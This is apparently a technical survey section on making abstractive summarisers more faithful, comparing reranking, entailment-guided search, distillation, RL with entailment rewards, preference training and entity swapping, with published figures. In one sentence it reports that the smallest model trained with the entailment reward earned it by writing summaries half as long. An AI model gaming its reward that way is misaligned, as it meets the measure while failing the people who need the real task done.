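Suppose reranking changes the summary for 120 of 500 documents, and raters judge 30 of the new summaries more faithful, 14 less faithful and 76 equally faithful. The net gain is 16 documents, or 3.2 percentage points, and a sign test gives p = 0.02. An unpaired comparison, with say 80.0% of summaries faithful before reranking and 83.2% after, would have a standard error of about 2.4 points and give p = 0.19. It would also require rating 1,000 summaries instead of 240.

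A smaller test can easily miss a real effect. If reranking improves two documents for every one it worsens, the sign test needs about 70 improved or worsened documents to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the rate in this example, finding that many would take about 800 documents.

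## Using entailment during generation or training instead

If no candidate in the pool is faithful, reranking cannot select a faithful summary. A new candidate can come from a different search, a retrained summariser or an edit to a finished summary.

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, suggest why most of the candidates for an XSum article may contain unsupported details. Articles about a footballer joining a new club often leave out the player's position, but 88% of the reference summaries in their sample of such stories mention it. A summariser trained on them tends to give a position whether or not the article does. In one case, the reference said that Cheltenham Town had signed "striker Brian Graham on a free transfer", and BART wrote that the club had signed the midfielder Scott Graham on loan. If the model assigns a low probability to summaries that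 omit the position, most candidates will include a guess.

### Entailment scores inside the search

Sridhar and Visser use the entailment classifier during beam search, so that the search can discard partial summaries early if they are likely to lead to false claims. Because entailment classifiers are trained on complete sentences, the system has to complete each partial summary before scoring it.

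1. Extend each partial summary in the beam with its most probable next words.
2. Complete every extension greedily, up to 60 tokens.
3. Score each completed summary for entailment, with the article as premise.
4. Mix this score with the probability of the new word, and add the result to the partial summary's running total.
5. Keep the partial summaries with the highest totals and discard the greedy completions.

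The mixture in step 4 is

mixed value = (1 − α) × word probability + α × entailment score

The table applies it to the second step of the earlier mine example, using invented entailment scores and α = 0.8, the paper's usual setting.

| Partial summary | Probability of last word | Greedy completion | Entailment score | Mixed value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine closes | 0.50 | Mine closes Friday | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
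| Mine may | 0.40 | Mine may close | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| Pit may | 0.70 | Pit may close | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The totals include 0.60 for "Mine" and 0.30 for "Pit" from the first step, because the system waits for a minimum number of words before it uses entailment. Ordinary beam search kept "Mine closes" and dropped "Pit may". With entailment, the search drops the false summary and keeps two partial summaries that both lead to faithful ones.

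The formula above follows the paper's equation, but the paper's algorithm attaches α to the word probability instead. The equation is probably correct, because the paper's example with α at 0 shows the ordinary beam, in which Venus Williams has died. Implementing the algorithm as printed with α at 0.8 would give entailment a weight of only 0.2.

The greedy completions also tended to use similar words whatever the partial summary contained. The system therefore makes the summariser attend mainly to article words related to the partial summary. One version masks the unrelated words completely (hard masking), and the other only reduces their weight (soft weighting).

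Four people rated summaries of 50 articles, drawn equally from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, for faithfulness. The soft version averaged 3.48 out of 5 and ordinary beam search 3.37. The paper marks the result as statistically significant against two other correction methods, but not against ordinary beam search. Automatic scores, from 820 articles per dataset, were mixed on XSum and fell on CNN/DailyMail:

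| Dataset and scorer | Beam search | Hard masking | Soft weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, SummaC (simpler version) | −0.358 | −0.289 | −0.279 |
| XSum, FactCC | 0.248 | 0.280 | 0.219 |
| CNN/DailyMail, SummaC (simpler version) | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| CNN/DailyMail, FactCC | 0.352 | 0.212 | 0.219 |

Sridhar and Visser suspect that these scorers favour the slightly more extractive summaries that ordinary beam search produces. They may be right, but they do not report separate human ratings for CNN/DailyMail, so the summaries there may really have become less faithful.

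The method can also replace one error with another. In one article, Atletico Madrid lost to a late goal by a player called Charles. Ordinary beam search credited the only goal to Cristiano Ronaldo, whom the article never mentions. With entailment scores and soft weighting, the summary said Atletico had "lost 1-0 to Charles at the Nou Camp", which presents the player as a team and invents the stadium.

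The paper reports no timings. With a beam size of 5, the algorithm as written completes and scores 50 extensions at every step, although the text implies 10. A 20-token summary would therefore take roughly 200 to 1,000 classifier calls, compared with five for reranking whole summaries. Sridhar and Visser propose saving time by scoring only every few tokens, and say that the beams stay on the same path. On XSum, however, the SummaC score was −0.340 whether they scored every two, four or eight tokens. If the other settings were the same, scoring less often lost about three quarters of the gain from −0.358 to −0.289.

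### Lookahead with a similarity score

Wan and colleagues also complete partial summaries greedily, but they score them with BS-Fact, the similarity measure from their reranking experiments, instead of an entailment classifier. For a partial summary *y* of a document *x*, the search maximises

log p(y | x) + w × h(completed summary, x)

where *h* is the BS-Fact score and *w* its weight. They set *w* to 55 on XSum and 25 on CNN/DailyMail. Such large weights are necessary because BS-Fact scores lie close together. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 adds 0.55 on XSum, which is enough to offset a 1.7-fold difference in probability. To limit the cost, the system looks ahead only for the five most probable next words.

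Scoring works better on completed summaries than on unfinished text. With greedy decoding on XSum, it reduced the DAE error rate from 65.4% to 60.5% when applied to completed summaries, but only to 64.1% when applied to unfinished text.

Human raters found no errors in 56.5% of XSum summaries generated with beam search and lookahead, compared with 49.5% for reranking and 43.5% for ordinary beam search. The paper's text gives the lead over reranking as five points, but its table shows seven. If the ratings are treated as independent samples, the 13-point gain over ordinary beam search is about 2.6 standard errors. The lead over reranking, a simpler method, is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. On CNN/DailyMail, lookahead and reranking both reached 98.5%.

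Lookahead also did best on informativeness, scoring 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DailyMail, against 1.0 and −2.8 for reranking. Of the systems that people rated for informativeness, only sampling had lower ROUGE-L scores, so ROUGE was a poor guide to what readers valued. On the 200 rated XSum articles, lookahead scored 7% lower than beam search on a measure of abstractiveness.

Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.77 for reranking and 0.39 for greedy decoding. It may actually take longer. An appendix lists 33 hours for the XSum test set, or about ten seconds for each of its 11,334 articles, and around 70 hours for CNN/DailyMail, or 22 seconds each. The timed version also scored slightly differently from the one in the main results, so it may have used settings that need less computation.

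Lookahead can also be combined with reranking. Reranking its beams with all four faithfulness scores reduced the DAE error rate on XSum from 50.0% to 41.0%, but DAE was one of those scores, and people did not rate the combined system's summaries.

### Blocking words that lack support

PINOCCHIO, a system by King and colleagues, applies eight quick checks to each proposed word instead of calling a classifier. The checks cover how confident the summariser is, whether the word resembles the part of the article that the summariser is attending to, and whether the word is too common to be a likely hallucination. The search cannot use a word that fails every check. If no word is left, the search goes back a step, and after repeated failures the system may return no summary.

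Human raters judged 42.2% of PINOCCHIO's XSum summaries fully consistent with the source, compared with 28.7% of BART's. But PINOCCHIO returned 211 summaries and BART 282. PINOCCHIO produced only 8 more fully consistent summaries than BART (89 compared with 81), but 79 fewer that were not fully consistent (122 compared with 201). Most of the improvement on XSum therefore came from withholding bad summaries. On a second task, describing scientific concepts from research papers, PINOCCHIO also returned fewer outputs, but the number of fully consistent ones rose from 56 to 82, so it must have written better descriptions.

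The checks need no training, but the researchers set the thresholds by inspecting about 20 examples per dataset. A new summariser or type of text would probably need new thresholds.

### Distilling reranked summaries into the model

Training moves the extra work to a time before anyone asks for a summary. In Wan and colleagues' version, a teacher system summarises the training articles with reranking or lookahead, and a student model learns from both the original references and the teacher's summaries:

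loss = loss on the reference + λ × loss on the teacher's summary

They set λ to 1, so both counted equally. The student is the same size as the teacher and decodes greedily, without a faithfulness scorer. For this experiment, the reranking teacher used only BS-Fact.

| System on XSum | DAE error rate | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 65.4% | 36.2 | 0.39 |
| Reranking teacher | 56.3% | 36.5 | 0.77 |
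| Its student | 58.8% | 36.6 | 0.47 |
| Lookahead teacher | 52.5% | 35.9 | 3.00 |
| Its student | 58.0% | 36.5 | 0.49 |

The student trained from the reranking teacher kept 73% of that teacher's improvement, and the one trained from the lookahead teacher kept 57%. The two students ended up almost equal, so the slower teacher was hardly worth the extra time.

Generating the training summaries took about 24 GPU-hours with reranking and 80 with lookahead, and training a student took another 40. At the speeds in the table, distilling reranking would save as much computing time as it took after about 770,000 summaries, and distilling lookahead after about 170,000. An organisation that has to train a summariser anyway would reach that point sooner.

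A student can also serve as the next teacher. Its beam search produces a new pool of candidates, so repeated rounds can reach summaries that were not in the original pools. Over five rounds of reranking, the DAE error rate fell from 58.8% to 45.9%, and the student overtook the original teacher in the second round. But ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 to 33.6, and FactCC rose only from 23.5 to 25.5. No human raters evaluated these summaries, and in each round the model could again learn to produce whatever BS-Fact wrongly scores highly.

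### Entailment as a training reward

Reinforcement learning uses the classifier more directly. The summariser generates a summary, the classifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more probable.

ASM, the AgreeSum summariser trained by Pang and colleagues, started as a PEGASUS model trained on articles and summaries. During further training, a T5-small classifier compared each sampled summary with the four articles in the cluster and gave 1 for each article that supported it and −1 for each that did not. The reward was the sum, so a summary supported by three articles scored 2. Because the reward needs no reference summary, ASM could also learn from unlabelled clusters.

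When trained on entailment alone, the summariser stopped producing meaningful text. Pang and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to distinguish the model's summaries from human-written ones, and also rewarded the summariser for producing summaries that the classifier could not easily distinguish.

Human raters found ASM's summaries without reranking better supported by the articles than the three other AgreeSum summarisers' summaries with reranking. ASM's training differed from theirs in more than the entailment reward, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

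Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used much larger models. They first trained T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, on XSum in the ordinary way. An equally large classifier trained on ANLI then supplied the reward, and a penalty kept the new model close to the original:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(p_original / p_new)

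Here p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the summary. Suppose a change raises the probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9, but the new model must give the summary ten times the probability that the original did. With α = 0.1, the change gains 0.53 from entailment and loses 0.23 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.30. With α = 0.2, the net gain is only 0.01, because the entailment gain falls to 0.47 and the penalty rises to 0.46.

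Three raters judged each system's summaries of 100 test articles. The classifier's figures cover the full test set.

| Training | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (humans) | Captures the main idea (humans) | Concise (humans) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Only on references that the classifier accepted | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
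| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The 29-point gain in human-judged support is far too large to be noise, and raters also found the summaries more concise and more likely to capture the main idea. Filtering the training data with the same classifier achieved much less (second row).

Part of the gain came from making summaries less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with α = 0.2, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had switched to vaguer wording, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". This is usually an improvement for XSum, whose references contain many unsupported details, but it could make a summariser worse if its details are already mostly correct.

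With α = 0.1, raters rejected about 43% of the summaries and the classifier only 5%. If the two samples are comparable, the classifier accepted nearly nine in ten of the unsupported summaries that remained. Reranking with the same classifier after training would correct little more. Many of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article did not give his job.

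Roit and colleagues did not test reranking, so their results cannot show whether it would have achieved part of the gain with much less computation. One training run took 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,088 chip-hours, and the search for good settings took 24 runs. The trained model can write summaries without a classifier or beam search. Of the three model sizes tested, the smallest, with 220 million parameters, learned to earn the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

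### Training on marked errors and preference pairs

More recent work trains on examples of unfaithful text as well as faithful text. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, collected about 112,000 summaries from four small language models and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words. They compared three ways of using the marks:

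- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words.
- Unlikelihood training rewards the model for giving the marked words a low probability.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

The baseline was trained only on the faithful summaries. The table shows results for dialogue summaries, with G-Eval consistency scores out of 5 followed by AlignScore.

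| Training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.04 / 0.868 | 4.58 / 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.09 / 0.873 | 4.64 / 0.918 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.17 / 0.896 | 4.75 / 0.918 |
| Task vector negation | 4.01 / 0.878 | 4.76 / 0.928 |

Unlikelihood training looks like the safest choice because it worked across a wide range of weights for the unfaithful examples. Gradient ascent helped only at a very small weight, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. However, all the evidence comes from automatic metrics, and G-Eval ran on GPT-4o, which had also marked the errors. AlignScore is a more independent measure, but its gains are small.

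Lakara and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one. Each pair consists of a correct summary and a version to which a language model has added errors. The table gives faithfulness scores, with a maximum of 1, for models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
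| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the smallest model most, but gave no further improvement over ordinary fine-tuning in models with 3 billion parameters or more. The smallest model scored 0.77 when the false summaries in its training pairs had altered facts and a little invented material. When they had a lot of invented material, it scored 0.71, which was lower than before training. Lakara and colleagues suggest that if the two summaries in a pair differ too much, the model learns the style of the correct one instead of its faithfulness.

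A reranker could supply more natural pairs by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates from each pool. The classifier's mistakes would end up in the training data, so people should check a sample of the pairs before training.

### Swapping names and numbers after generation

Editing creates the missing candidate from a finished summary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, did this for names, dates and quantities:

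1. Find each name or quantity in the summary that does not appear in the article.
2. Replace it with others of the same type from the article, producing one variant for each replacement.
3. Score the variants and the original with a trained classifier, and return the best.

In one example, BART wrote that Ban Ki-moon "was elected for a second term in 2007". The article does not contain that year, and the system replaced it with 21 June 2011, the date the article gives for his re-election.

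Step 3 is a form of reranking in which the candidates differ by only a few words. Chen and colleagues found MNLI-style classifiers unsatisfactory for this, so they trained their own. Their training data paired XSum references whose names and quantities all appeared in the article with copies in which they had replaced a name or quantity with another.

The system changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries. Two experts judged 95 of the changed ones before and after editing.

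| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The gain is about 4.7 percentage points over all summaries, including the 87% that the system left unchanged. Many of the remaining errors may be worse than the originals. For example, the system changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was correct but not in the article, to 39. It also changed "three fugitives" to "two", although a reader could work out the correct number from the article. A sensible safeguard would be to delete an unsupported detail when no replacement scores well, instead of always keeping a name or number in its place.

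Swapping names and quantities cannot correct a wrong verb or a false connection between two people. In tests on four older summarisers, the classifier detected 57% to 62% of the hallucinated summaries from three of them, but only 38% of those from the fourth, which was based on BERT and whose errors less often involved names and quantities. The method may therefore help less with stronger summarisers.

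### Choosing an option

The times below are for BART on XSum.

| Option | What it can fix | Access to the summariser | Cost per summary | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Errors that at least one candidate avoids | Several outputs per source | 0.77 seconds | No effect when all candidates share the error |
| Entailment inside the search | False claims that begin with an early choice of word | Control of decoding and attention | Hundreds of completions and classifier calls | Slow, with lower automatic scores on CNN/DailyMail |
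| Lookahead with BS-Fact | The same | Control of decoding | 3 seconds, perhaps 10 | More copying from the source |
| Blocking unsupported words | Guessed details | Word probabilities and attention | No published timing, but no extra model | Missing summaries |
| Distillation | Errors that the teacher's method corrects | Weights | About 0.5 seconds, after training | Learning the scorer's mistakes |
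| Entailment reward | Frequent errors that the classifier detects | Weights | Ordinary decoding, after expensive training | Short, vague or meaningless summaries |
| Marked errors or preference pairs | Errors like those in the training examples | Weights | Ordinary decoding, after training | Little gain for larger models |
| Swapping names and numbers | Wrong details whose correct value is in the source | Only the finished summary | A search for names and a few classifier calls | Turning an unsupported detail into a false one |

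Plain reranking is the right choice when many labelled pools contain both faithful and unfaithful candidates, and the classifier picks the faithful ones more often than the summariser's own ranking does. It also suits commercial models that return several samples but give no access to their weights or decoding. It is easy to undo, and a better classifier can replace the old one without retraining the summariser.

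If most of the bad pools contain no faithful candidate, the next step should depend on the labelled errors. If these are mainly wrong names and numbers that the source could correct, swapping is worth a trial. For other frequent errors, training makes sense if the weights are available and the volume is high enough to justify the cost. At low volumes, the extra computation for lookahead may be acceptable. For the remaining sources, it is safer to return no summary or ask a person to write one.
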